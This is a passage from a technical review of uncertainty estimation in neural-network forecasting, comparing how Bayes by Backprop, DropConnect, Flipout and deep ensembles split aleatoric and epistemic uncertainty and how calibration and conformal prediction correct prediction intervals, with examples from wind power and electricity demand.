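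Several engineering studies report that their uncertainty estimates passed such checks. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, added measurement noise to the data for a Bayesian network that predicts how transformer insulation ages. The aleatoric estimate rose and the epistemic estimate stayed stable. The recurrent network in *Single- to multi-fidelity history-dependent learning with uncertainty quantification and disentanglement* (2025) gave narrower epistemic intervals with more training sequences and wider ones outside the training range. These results show that the estimates change in the expected direction, but checking their size requires data with known noise.

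### A curve with known noise

Chen and Yu generated such data from the formula

$$Y = X \sin X + XZ + \varepsilon,$$

where $Z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. A network that receives only $X$ has to treat the effect of $Z$ as noise. The true noise variance is then $0.09x^2 + 0.09$, which averages 3.09 over the test cases.

They drew five datasets with $X$ between 0 and 10 and trained two-head networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. They compared Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo DropConnect (deleting 1% of the weights) and deep ensembles of five networks. The table shows averages over the five datasets. Its last column is the average squared distance between the combined forecast and the true curve. This distance should be close to the epistemic estimate if that estimate is the right size.

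| Method | Training cases | Aleatoric estimate (true value 3.09) | Epistemic estimate | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1,000 | 3.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| DropConnect | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

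The epistemic estimate fell with more data for all three methods, as it should. But with 100 cases, Bayes by Backprop had the lowest epistemic estimate and by far the worst forecast. Its squared error was about 20 times its epistemic estimate, because the networks it sampled all made much the same mistake. In the dataset that Chen and Yu plot, the sampled networks underestimated the height of the curve's last peak.

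The missing error turned up in the aleatoric column. If $g(x)$ is the true average outcome and $\mu_w(x)$ the mean forecast under weight draw $w$, the expected squared error of a single draw is

$$\sigma^2(x) + \operatorname{Var}_q\big(\mu_w(x)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_q[\mu_w(x)] - g(x)\big)^2.$$

The last term is the error common to all the draws. The variance head is trained on squared errors, so it tends towards the sum of all three terms, not just the noise. For Bayes by Backprop with 100 cases, the sum is 3.09 + 0.44 + 8.88 = 12.4, close to the estimate of 11.1.

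The total predicted variance was still about right, at 11.5 compared with an actual squared error of 12.0, so an interval built from it would have had a sensible average width. Ten times as much data removed about 99% of the error in the mean, but a forecaster who trusted the split would have concluded that 96% of the uncertainty was noise that more data could not remove.

This comparison is not quite like for like, because Chen and Yu trained the DropConnect networks and the ensembles with the $\beta$-NLL loss but Bayes by Backprop with the ordinary NLL. The loss matters as much as the method. With 500 cases and the ordinary NLL, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate was 5.44 and its epistemic estimate 1.08. With $\beta = 0.5$, they were 3.32 and 0.05. Raising $\beta$ to 1 doubled the epistemic estimate to 0.10 but left the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole forecast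 distribution against the outcome, almost unchanged. A good CRPS therefore doesn't show which split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is right.

The epistemic estimates also fell by different amounts, about sevenfold for the ensemble, between three- and fourfold for Bayes by Backprop, and only a third for DropConnect. According to *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), epistemic uncertainty shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records when the data can determine every parameter, but this is not guaranteed for networks with far more weights than they need. A fall of less than tenfold is therefore not in itself a fault. With 1,000 cases, DropConnect's estimate was three times the squared error of its mean. Osband's objection to a fixed drop rate predicts this result.

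### A new input and an unfamiliar range

Giving the networks $Z$ as a second input reduces the true noise variance from 3.09 to 0.09. With 500 training cases, the aleatoric estimate fell for every method on every dataset, to 0.09 for the ensemble, 0.24 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.53 for DropConnect. The last two are too high by roughly the amount the three-term formula predicts. For DropConnect, the formula's terms (the noise, the spread between draws and the shared error) add up to 0.47, close to the estimate of 0.53.

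The epistemic estimates also fell. An extra input makes a model harder to fit, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn, but here it removed most of the noise around the curve, which had a larger effect. Adding an input can therefore raise or lower the epistemic estimates.

Chen and Yu then took networks trained on 1,000 cases and tested them with $X$ between 10 and 15, outside the training range. The draws disagreed more there on average, so the epistemic estimate rose as it should, but not nearly enough. The sampled curves kept falling while the true curve turned up. Intervals meant to hold 90% of outcomes held only 29.8% to 34.5%, depending on the method, so an operator who sees a wider band in a deep freeze could still be badly overconfident.

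### Power from a working wind turbine

Chen and Yu repeated the tests on ten-minute records from one turbine in 2018, training on up to 39,511 of them and testing on 4,979 later ones. The networks estimated the turbine's current power from its power over the past 100 minutes and from past and current wind speed. Because the inputs included current wind speed, this was not a forecast. The table gives variances in thousandths, with power as a fraction of 3,600 kW.

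| Method | Share of records | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Coverage of the 90% interval | Predicted variance ÷ actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 92.1% | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 1.16 | 0.08 | 95.5% | 1.65 |
| DropConnect | 10% | 1.41 | 0.59 | 95.5% | 1.33 |
| DropConnect | 100% | 1.72 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 1.89 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 10% | 1.73 | 0.39 | 95.2% | 1.47 |
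| Bayes by Backprop | 100% | 1.27 | 0.006 | 91.4% | 1.39 |

The epistemic estimate again fell for every method, but for Bayes by Backprop it fell 65-fold with ten times the records. Chen and Yu traced most of this drop to longer training. They used the same number of passes through the data at every size, so the networks with larger training sets also got about ten times as many updates. When they kept 10% of the records and trained Bayes by Backprop four times as long, its epistemic estimate fell 47-fold with no new data. Its CRPS improved, but its coverage dropped from 95.2% to 85.5%.

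The weight on the KL term may have contributed. Chen and Yu divided the term by the number of mini-batches, as Graves does, and then multiplied it by 0.03. If their data loss is a sum over each mini-batch, the KL term had only 3% of its proper weight, which would make the learned spreads too small. Both problems would affect Flipout too.

To find out why the ensemble's aleatoric estimate had more than doubled, Chen and Yu trained ensembles on 10% and 100% of the records, with the same starting weights and number of updates. The estimate was still higher with all the records (1.18) than with 10% after the longer training (0.30). The networks trained on 10% had overfitted, as further training roughly halved their error on the records they had seen but hardly changed it on other records from the same period. The variance head was fitted to these smaller errors, and coverage fell to 86.7%. The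 estimate from 10% of the records was therefore too low, but the one from the full data was probably too high, since the predicted variance was 1.65 times the actual squared error.

Adding wind speed to the power history lowered the aleatoric estimate by 48% to 63% and made all three methods more accurate. Most of the gain came at wind speeds of 6 to 12 metres per second, where a small change in wind speed causes a large change in power.

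Extending the power history from 100 minutes to six hours served as a control, because it changed the CRPS by less than 3% and so added little information. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate barely changed, but DropConnect's rose by 13% and Bayes by Backprop's by 11%. True aleatoric uncertainty cannot rise on average when the forecaster has more information, so these rises are estimation error. A change of about 10% in the estimate after adding an input is therefore weak evidence that the true uncertainty changed.

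The turbine sometimes recorded zero power in winds that usually produce a lot. All three methods gave these cases a high aleatoric estimate. The networks within the ensemble, and those sampled with Bayes by Backprop, also disagreed more about these cases, but the DropConnect networks disagreed more about ordinary high output.

### Flipout with and without its prior

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022) compared dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and ensembles on almost the same curve, with 1,000 training cases. Dropout at a 25% rate and DropConnect at 10% overestimated epistemic uncertainty within the training range. Beyond that range, the ensembles and Flipout predicted constant noise while the true noise kept growing.

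Valdenegro-Toro and Mori then trained networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each photograph, which showed how ambiguous it was. Flipout had almost no epistemic uncertainty, even for faces it classified wrongly, and was the least accurate method, at 70.1% compared with 76.7% for dropout and 77.8% for the ensemble. They attributed the low epistemic uncertainty to Flipout's variance reduction and advised against using Flipout to separate the two parts.

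This explanation is probably wrong, because Flipout reduces the noise in the training gradients, not the spread of the learned weights. The likelier cause is that Valdenegro-Toro and Mori disabled the prior, so their result is weak evidence about Flipout. Mohd Azman's bachelor's thesis on predicting air pollution in an Italian city, *Disentangling Uncertainty in Regression for Out-of-Distribution Data*, is weak evidence for a similar reason. It found Flipout unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, but Mohd Azman set the KL weight very low.

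Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and colleagues later ran a comparison in which Flipout had a working prior. They varied the number of training records and the share of wrong labels in four classification datasets, and concluded that Flipout and deep ensembles responded most reliably to changes in epistemic uncertainty. That conclusion applies when uncertainty is split using entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecast spreads its probability over the possible classes. They also tested the classification version of the two-head network on a set of small photographs. Its epistemic estimate did not fall consistently with more data under dropout or DropConnect.

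### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If the two parts measure different things, they should not rank every input the same way. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) checked this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including dropout and deep ensembles. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. A correlation of 1 would mean the two estimates put the images in the same order, so the second would add no information about which images are uncertain for which reason.

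Some correlation between the two parts is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, which makes them both noisier and less well learned. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation.

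De Jong and colleagues object to using the correlation between the two estimates as a test, because if the true uncertainties rise and fall together, accurate estimates must do so too. Electricity demand is a plausible example, since deep freezes are rare and may also make demand noisier. The objection is sound, but their own experiments still show problems with the estimates. On small photographs, the aleatoric estimate usually rose with more training data, as it did for the turbine ensemble. Across their datasets, the aleatoric estimate from the entropy-based split had a correlation of about 0.6 with changes that should have affected only the epistemic part.

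These results apply only partly to forecasting. Entropy has a maximum, so when an image's aleatoric estimate reaches it, the epistemic estimate must be zero. The variance formula doesn't impose this limit. With more turbine records, the ensemble's two estimates moved in opposite directions, so they were at least not duplicates of each other.

### Error that every weight draw shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem isn't limited to any one method. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure how far the model may be from the truth. Part of that distance is bias, which comes from limited data and from the regularisation that every network needs. Weight draws from one trained network share its bias, and members of an ensemble trained in the same way on the same records largely share theirs. The spread between them therefore leaves out the bias, which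 is instead included in the variance head's noise estimate.

Their demonstration uses a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble flattened the oscillations. Its members agreed closely in that region, and the ensemble predicted substantial noise there even though the data had hardly any. More data made the members agree more closely without removing the error. Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods.

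They also argue that the spread is incomplete even as a measure of variance. A network's forecast depends on which records happened to be in the training set and on chance events in training, such as the starting weights. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the second respect. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the same curve and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks served as the reference:

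| Source of the epistemic estimate | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20% drop rate | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational network | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The dropout estimate was much too small with 100 cases and hardly changed with 500. The variational estimate changed a lot, from too high with 100 cases to somewhat too low with 500.

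The order changed on a real task, predicting New York taxi trip times. The researchers split 1.2 million records into 100 separate sets and trained five networks on each, which gave a reference variance of about 0.013. Dropout's estimate was 0.011, the ensemble's 0.008 and the variational network's 0.006. The variational network also estimated the noise variance at 1.89, compared with 0.12 from an ensemble trained on all the records, probably because it had fitted the average trip badly. These two experiments do not support a general ranking of dropout and variational layers.

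Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty. This advice suits deep ensembles better than dropout, which can also overestimate that uncertainty, as DropConnect did on the synthetic curve.

### Comparing inputs and choosing new data

The split can still be useful if it ranks inputs correctly. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) says it should guide data collection, with more records collected where epistemic uncertainty is high and richer ones where aleatoric uncertainty is high. A demand forecaster might use the split to decide between buying an older archive of cold winters and paying for a better temperature forecast.

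Jain and Bates also defend using ensembles to measure epistemic uncertainty. They retrained classifiers many times on randomly reweighted versions of the data and with different random seeds. Most of the epistemic uncertainty came from the randomness of training, which an ensemble captures. The taxi experiment is consistent with this, since training randomness made up about three quarters of the reference variance. Their disagreement with Jiménez and colleagues is about bias. Jain and Bates prove that their reweighting method recovers the Bayesian quantity, but only if the model can represent the truth exactly and has enough data to find it. Those conditions exclude the shared error that worries Jiménez and colleagues.

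A constant error in the size of the uncertainty estimates doesn't change how they rank inputs. The network in *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) produced a map of epistemic uncertainty across a structure. Changing the number of training samples raised or lowered the map's overall level but left its pattern broadly the same. If the same held for electricity demand, an operator could trust the estimates to show which conditions the model had learned least well, even if their size in gigawatts was unreliable.

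Shared errors can change the order, however. With 100 cases, Bayes by Backprop estimated high noise at the peak and little epistemic uncertainty, so a forecaster would have looked for new inputs when more records were needed. In Foong and colleagues' ship-propulsion experiment, choosing records by a variational network's variance worked much worse than choosing them at random. A forecaster can run the same experiment on an existing archive by hiding most of the records, using the epistemic estimate to choose which ones to restore, and comparing the result with a random choice.

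### What a failed test means

A failed test shows that the split is unreliable, but the interval may still be good, since errors in the two parts can cancel. An operator can still use the total to set tomorrow's reserve, but not to tell whether more data would shrink that reserve.

A large fall in the aleatoric estimate after training on more records means that the earlier estimate included forecasting errors that the network has since corrected. A rise suggests that the network was overfitting the smaller training set. Comparing the squared error on training records with the error on later validation records will usually confirm the cause.

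If the epistemic estimate stays high as records accumulate, the likely cause is a fixed drop rate, which should be tuned or learned instead. If the estimate falls much faster than the number of records grows, training the forecaster for longer on the same records will test whether the estimate depends on training time. A further fall would mean that it does, and with variational layers the weight on the KL term is the next thing to check.

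Adding an input to the forecaster may not lower the aleatoric estimate. If the point forecast's error doesn't change either, the input probably holds no new information and the estimate is behaving correctly. If the error falls, the variance head is at fault.

An epistemic estimate that stays low on unfamiliar inputs can't be used to flag them. A separate measure of distance from the training data, like the one in Mucsányi and colleagues' better pair, is safer. For demand forecasting, a simple start would be to count past evenings with similar temperature, calendar and recent load.

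None of these changes reliably reveals a bias that all the weight draws share, but later data can. Averaging the errors over a group of similar validation evenings cancels most of the noise and leaves the bias. With noise of 1.2 GW and 35 independent evenings, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.2 GW, so a bias of 1 GW stands out. With only four deep-freeze evenings, the standard deviation is 0.6 GW, and an average error of 1 GW could be due to chance.

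Changing the training procedure can also help. In *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, Yi and Bessa (2025) train one network to predict the mean and a second to predict the first network's squared errors. They then train a Bayesian network with the variance fixed at the second network's estimate, which keeps the mean and the variance from interfering with each other during training. They tested the method on 18 datasets, including simulated materials with known noise, and report that it separated the two parts better and improved the mean. Their derivation assumes that the first network's own error vanishes as the amount of data grows. If that network misses a peak, the second will learn the miss as noise. Yi and Bessa suggest repeating the last two steps, but this helps only if the Bayesian network finds the peak.

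## Measuring and correcting calibration

Coverage is much easier to check than the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the operator only has to compare past prediction intervals with the actual demand.

### Counting outcomes in time order

Shuffling the hours before dividing them into training and test data would put most test hours between two training hours, and the intervals would look better than they will in use. The procedure therefore keeps the record in time order:

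1. Divide the record by date, with the earliest part for training, the next for validation and corrections, and the latest for testing.
2. Compute intervals for the test hours at several levels, such as 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.
3. Count the share of outcomes inside the intervals at each level.
4. Plot the observed share against the stated level. This is a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the intervals are too narrow.
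5. Record the average width of the intervals, and the NLL and CRPS of the whole forecast distribution.

Checking coverage at only one level can miss miscalibration. Suppose the noise in demand has a standard deviation of 0.8 GW in nine hours out of ten and 2.5 GW in the tenth, but the forecaster uses 1.05 GW for every hour. Its 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contain 58% and its 99% intervals contain only 97%.

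A forecaster can have perfect coverage at every level and still be useless. Suppose demand over the year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 GW. A forecaster that ignores its inputs and issues that curve every day lies on the diagonal of the calibration plot, but its 95% interval is 39 GW wide. A good forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 GW is equally well calibrated, with an interval 4.7 GW wide.

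NLL and CRPS distinguish the two because they depend on both width and calibration. The CRPS of one forecast is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|Y - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|Y - Y'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. With dropout or variational layers, the draws are the random outcomes sampled from each pass, so the expectations become simple averages. The result is in gigawatts, and for a forecast without any spread it equals the absolute error. A calibrated bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average CRPS of $0.56\sigma$, which is 0.7 GW for the good forecaster and 5.6 GW for the useless one. NLL also prefers the good forecaster, but it reacts more strongly to rare large misses, since its penalty grows with the square of the error and the CRPS penalty only in proportion to it.

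For a single interval, the Winkler score is simpler. It adds the interval's width to a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, where $\alpha$ is the allowed share of misses. At the 95% level, a miss of 1 GW adds as much to the score as 40 GW of extra width.

### How precise an observed coverage is

A test set gives only an estimate of coverage. If the misses are independent, the standard error of the observed share is

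$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is the true coverage and $n$ the number of test points. With 250 points and a true coverage of 95%, it is 1.4 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often show anything from 92% to 98%. Cutting the standard error to half a point takes 1,900 points.

Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, accept a method if its observed coverage is no more than 1.645 standard errors below the stated level. For 250 points at a stated level of 95%, the observed coverage must be at least 92.7%.

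Misses in hourly forecasts are rarely independent, because a cold front that the forecaster underestimates at 6 pm is usually still there at 7 pm. If the correlation between misses in neighbouring hours is 0.5 and halves with each further hour, the variance triples and the standard error for 250 hours rises to 2.4 percentage points. Those 250 hours also cover only about ten days, which may contain only one kind of weather. Resampling whole days or weeks of the test period gives a more realistic standard error than the formula.

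### Failures that an average hides

In the example with two noise levels, the 95% interval contains 99% of outcomes in ordinary hours but only 59% in noisy ones. If the noisy hours are the winter peaks, the interval is too narrow when the operator needs the reserve.

The same thing can happen across the forecast horizon. Suppose the typical error grows steadily from 0.5 GW one hour ahead to 1.5 GW a day ahead, and the interval extends 2.14 GW either side of the forecast at every hour. Coverage then averages 95% over the 24 hours but is 85% at the last hour.

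Average coverage can also hide a change of regime. Coverage of 97% for ten months and 85% for the next two averages 95% for the year, although the forecaster is now badly calibrated. Schweizer and colleagues found a real example in daily pedestrian counts, where the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage varied between methods, and the methods' scores were among the worst on any dataset.

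The remedy is to report coverage separately by horizon, month and temperature band, although this leaves few observations in each group. Coverage measured on 40 peak evenings has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points even if the evenings are independent. With 20 deep-freeze evenings, a forecaster whose true coverage is only 80% still has a 7% chance of missing at most one, which gives a measured coverage of at least 95%.

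### Multiplying the standard deviation

The cheapest repair multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor $k$. For each validation case, divide the forecast error by the predicted standard deviation to get

$$z_v = \frac{y_v - \hat y_v}{\hat\sigma_v}.$$

The NLL on the validation data is lowest when $k^2$ equals the average of $z_v^2$. If that average is 1.44, then $k = 1.2$, and the 95% interval widens from ±1.96 to ±2.35 predicted standard deviations. Alternatively, $k$ can be the 95th percentile of $|z_v|$ divided by 1.96, which makes the 95% interval cover 95% of the validation data. Neither method requires retraining the network or changes the point forecast. Hortúa and Mora used this kind of scaling to calibrate their volatility forecasters, including those with Flipout layers.

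Fitting $k$ to the reliability diagram and fitting it by NLL can give different results. Hortúa, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Parameters Estimation for the Cosmic Microwave Background with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks to estimate three cosmological parameters from simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background. When they chose $k$ to bring the reliability diagram close to the diagonal, their 68.3% regions contained the true values in 68.6% of test maps. Fitting $k$ by NLL improved the NLL from −5.93 to −6.06, but the regions then contained the true values in 79.0% of maps. An operator who cares about coverage should therefore fit $k$ to coverage and check the NLL separately.

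A single scaling factor cannot correct intervals that are too wide in some hours and too narrow in others. In the example with two noise levels, the 95% interval already has the right overall coverage, so the fitted factor is 1 and coverage at the winter peaks stays at 59%. Separate factors for cold and mild days can help if each group has enough validation cases.

Scaling also leaves the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic variance unchanged. In the five-draw example, $k = 1.2$ multiplies both variances by 1.44, which raises the aleatoric part from 25 to 36 and the epistemic part from 4.4 to 6.3, so the epistemic share stays at 15%. Scaling therefore cannot correct a wrong split, such as the one that Bayes by Backprop gave for Chen and Yu's curve with 100 cases.

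The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on where the scaling factor is applied. Hortúa and colleagues note that scaling only the variance output of each pass changes only the aleatoric part. Reaching the same total of 42.3 that way would multiply the aleatoric part by 1.5 and cut the epistemic share to 10%. Neither choice is based on information about which part was wrong, so a forecaster who reports the parts should also report their values before scaling.

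### Choosing the drop rate by coverage

A higher drop rate widens the prediction intervals, so a user can train the network at several rates and keep the one whose intervals have the right coverage on validation data, rather than the one with the best log-likelihood.

Bonas, Giani and colleagues (2024), in *CESAR*, calibrated the drop rate of a model that forecasts hourly wind speed at 65,536 grid points around Riyadh. One network compresses each wind map and reconstructs it, and another forecasts the compressed version. Dropout represents only the uncertainty in the reconstruction, while an ensemble of the forecasting networks, each with different random weights, represents the uncertainty over time. The best-calibrated drop rate was 79% on simulated fluid flow and 70% on the wind data, far above the roughly 10% that is usual for accuracy.

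On the wind data, the dropout intervals had these average coverages:

| Stated level | Observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 89.4% |
| 80% | 83.6% |

The 95% interval is slightly too narrow and the 80% interval slightly too wide. Raising the drop rate would widen both, so no single rate can correct both. The forecasts over time came closer to their nominal levels, with coverage of 95.7%, 91.0% and 80.4%, but the test period was a single day. For the average wind over the whole area, that leaves 24 outcomes, so each one changes coverage by 4.2 percentage points.

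Choosing the rate this way can reduce accuracy. Hortúa and colleagues found that raising the rate in one of their networks increased coverage of the 95.5% region from 84.2% to 98.4%. A rate of about 7% gave the right coverage, but 10% gave the most accurate estimates. The effect is extreme in the one-weight network, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Dropout can supply all of that spread only at a rate of 50%, which lowers the average forecast from 10 to 5. A second head for the noise removes the need for such high rates, so it should be added before tuning.

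### Adjusting the weight spread in Flipout layers

Flipout has no drop rate to tune for calibration, but a penalty on $\rho$, the parameter that sets each weight's spread, can serve a similar purpose. Hortúa and colleagues started $\rho$ at about −9, which gives a spread of about 0.0001. They describe two penalties with opposite effects. One is proportional to the sum of the $\rho$ values, so it lowers them and narrows the spreads. The other is proportional to the sum of their squares, so it raises them towards zero and widens the spreads. Raising $\rho$ to −5, for example, gives a spread of about 0.007.

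They trained a Flipout network with several penalty strengths and measured coverage on the test maps:

| Penalty strength | Coverage of the 68.3% region | Coverage of the 95.5% region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 91.9% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 65.1% | 92.9% |
| $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 68.2% | 95.2% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 89.6% | 99.4% |

With about 10,000 test maps, the standard error is 0.2 points at the 95.5% level, so these differences are real. The rising coverage is consistent with a penalty that widens the weight distribution, but Hortúa and colleagues write that the penalty narrows it. Anyone copying the method should therefore check the direction of the effect on validation data first.

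The penalty is added to the loss alongside the KL term, so the network no longer minimises the plain ELBO, and each penalty strength requires a new training run. It failed completely on a second network with batch renormalisation, which rescales the units' values at every layer. Hortúa and colleagues attribute the failure to this rescaling, since it cancels much of the effect that a wider weight spread would have on the output. Changing the drop rate did little to calibrate the same network, and changing the prior's width did not work well either. They concluded that it is better to train for accuracy and calibrate afterwards.

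### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval directly from errors on held-out data. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside $n$ other cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, compute a score that measures how badly the forecast missed, such as $|y - \hat y|$ or $|y - \hat y|/\hat\sigma$.
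3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. Forecast $\hat y \pm q$ with the first score, or $\hat y \pm q\hat\sigma$ with the second.

With 250 calibration cases and a 95% level, $q$ is the 239th smallest score. With fewer than 19 cases, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

The guarantee is that

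$$\Pr(y \text{ is in the interval}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, and for noise of any shape. It requires only that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the chance that it is among the 239 smallest of 251 is 239/251, or 95.2%.

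The conformal guarantee of 95% coverage is an average over all calibration sets and all new cases, so coverage may be lower during a deep freeze. The score $|y-\hat y|$ gives every hour the same interval width. Dividing it by $\hat\sigma$ makes the width proportional to the network's own uncertainty estimate. This is nearly the same as multiplying the standard deviation by $q/1.96$, so it leaves the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

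Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, tested the correction on ten datasets with a stated level of 90%. They averaged 50 dropout passes through networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. One kind of network used only the spread of the passes (the means-only band described earlier), and the other had a second head for the noise. The table gives averages over 50 random splits for three of the datasets, with widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

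| Dataset | Network | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | Passes only | 35.2% | 90.1% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Power plant output | Two heads | 93.9% | 90.1% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Concrete strength | Passes only | 58.0% | 89.7% | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Concrete strength | Two heads | 94.2% | 90.1% | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Tennessee schools | Passes only | 30.9% | 90.5% | 0.75 | 3.10 |
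| Tennessee schools | Two heads | 88.4% | 90.4% | 2.87 | 3.05 |

Across all ten datasets, coverage from the passes alone ranged from 31% to 96% before conformal correction and from 89.7% to 91.3% after it. Coverage from the two-head networks was already between 86.5% and 100% before correction. A second head would therefore have provided most of the improvement that conformal correction made to the networks without one.

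The table also shows that an interval with correct coverage may not be very informative. On the schools data, the corrected dropout interval is 3.10 wide, compared with 3.24 for an interval that ignores the inputs. On the power plant data, the widths are 0.76 and 3.49.

Correcting calibration leaves fewer records for training. When Dewolf and colleagues set aside half of the training records for calibration, the share of the variance in concrete strength that the dropout network explained fell from 87.5% to 81.3%. This is why the two-head interval for concrete became wider even though its coverage came down. Setting aside only a quarter of the records made the intervals 7% narrower on average without a significant change in coverage. Calibrating on the training records avoids this loss of data, but training errors are too small for the correction to work properly, and coverage fell sharply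 for some of the models.

### Conformal intervals for time series

Dewolf and colleagues split their records at random, which makes exchangeability a reasonable assumption, and they did not use past values of the outcome as inputs because these would break it. A demand forecaster cannot avoid losing exchangeability, because demand drifts, the seasons change, and tomorrow's error resembles today's. Errors collected from May to September are therefore a poor guide to errors in January.

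One response, used by Schweizer and colleagues, is to keep only the most recent calibration scores in a window of fixed length. After each outcome, they add its score, discard the oldest and recompute $q$. If the forecast error suddenly doubles, coverage of a 95% interval drops to 67%. With a window of 250 hourly scores, coverage recovers to about 90% after 125 hours and to 95% after 250. A shorter window recovers faster but estimates $q$ from fewer misses, so the interval width varies more.

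In 2021, Xu and Xie had already combined a moving window with an ensemble trained on resampled data, so they did not need a separate calibration set. Their method updates only the interval's width and keeps the trained ensemble fixed, so it adapts slowly when the level of the series shifts. A 2024 successor replaced the ensemble's point forecasts with forecasts of the interval's upper and lower ends.

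Schweizer and colleagues add one procedure that works with any score and any forecaster that produces sampled forecasts. Some scores, such as one based on the distance from the outcome to the nearest sampled forecasts, have no simple formula for the ends of the interval, so the program starts from the median forecast and searches outwards for the values at which the score equals $q$. They compared dropout (100 passes), two kinds of ensemble, and quantile regression, which trains a network to forecast chosen percentiles directly. They tested 90% intervals on energy, traffic, finance and mixed series.

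The results depended on whether the sampled spread resembled the real errors. On a synthetic wave whose noise grew with its height, uncorrected dropout intervals covered far too few of the true values. The conformal step corrected this, but quantile regression gave better-scoring intervals because it had learned where the noise was large. When the researchers added oscillations absent from the training data and stopped updating the window, the dropout intervals that scaled with the spread of the passes kept valid coverage, while none of the quantile-regression intervals did. Dropout did better here than in Djupskås and colleagues' gap experiments, although this network received recent values of the changed series as inputs and forecast only one step ahead.

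On real data, adapting interval width to dropout's spread sometimes made the intervals worse. In a weekly series, they were too narrow and missed too often, even after correction. On the pandemic pedestrian counts, no combination fully recovered. Schweizer and colleagues suggest discarding any method whose coverage falls below a threshold, then choosing the one with the best Winkler score, modified to add an extra penalty for undercoverage.

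All their tests used one-step-ahead forecasts. A forecast made a day in advance can't be scored until a day later, so the window always lags by at least 24 hours. Errors also grow with the horizon, so the operator needs a separate window and a separate $q$ for each hour ahead. Even then, each 95% interval covers only its own hour, so the chance that all 24 hours of tomorrow stay inside their intervals is lower than 95%.

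## Dropout and Flipout compared on forecasting tasks

Published comparisons differ on whether dropout or variational layers give better forecast intervals. Dropout beat Flipout in every setting of a 2022 test on pollution and air pressure, but a variational network clearly beat dropout in a 2021 test on city air quality. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the methods, especially whether the networks estimated the noise.

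### Six methods on pollution and air pressure

Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression*, made the most direct comparison. They used hourly readings of fine-particle pollution in Beijing and of air pressure at a weather station in Jena, Germany. They tested a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a second network with LSTM layers in place of those hidden layers. Both networks forecast the next hour from the past 12.

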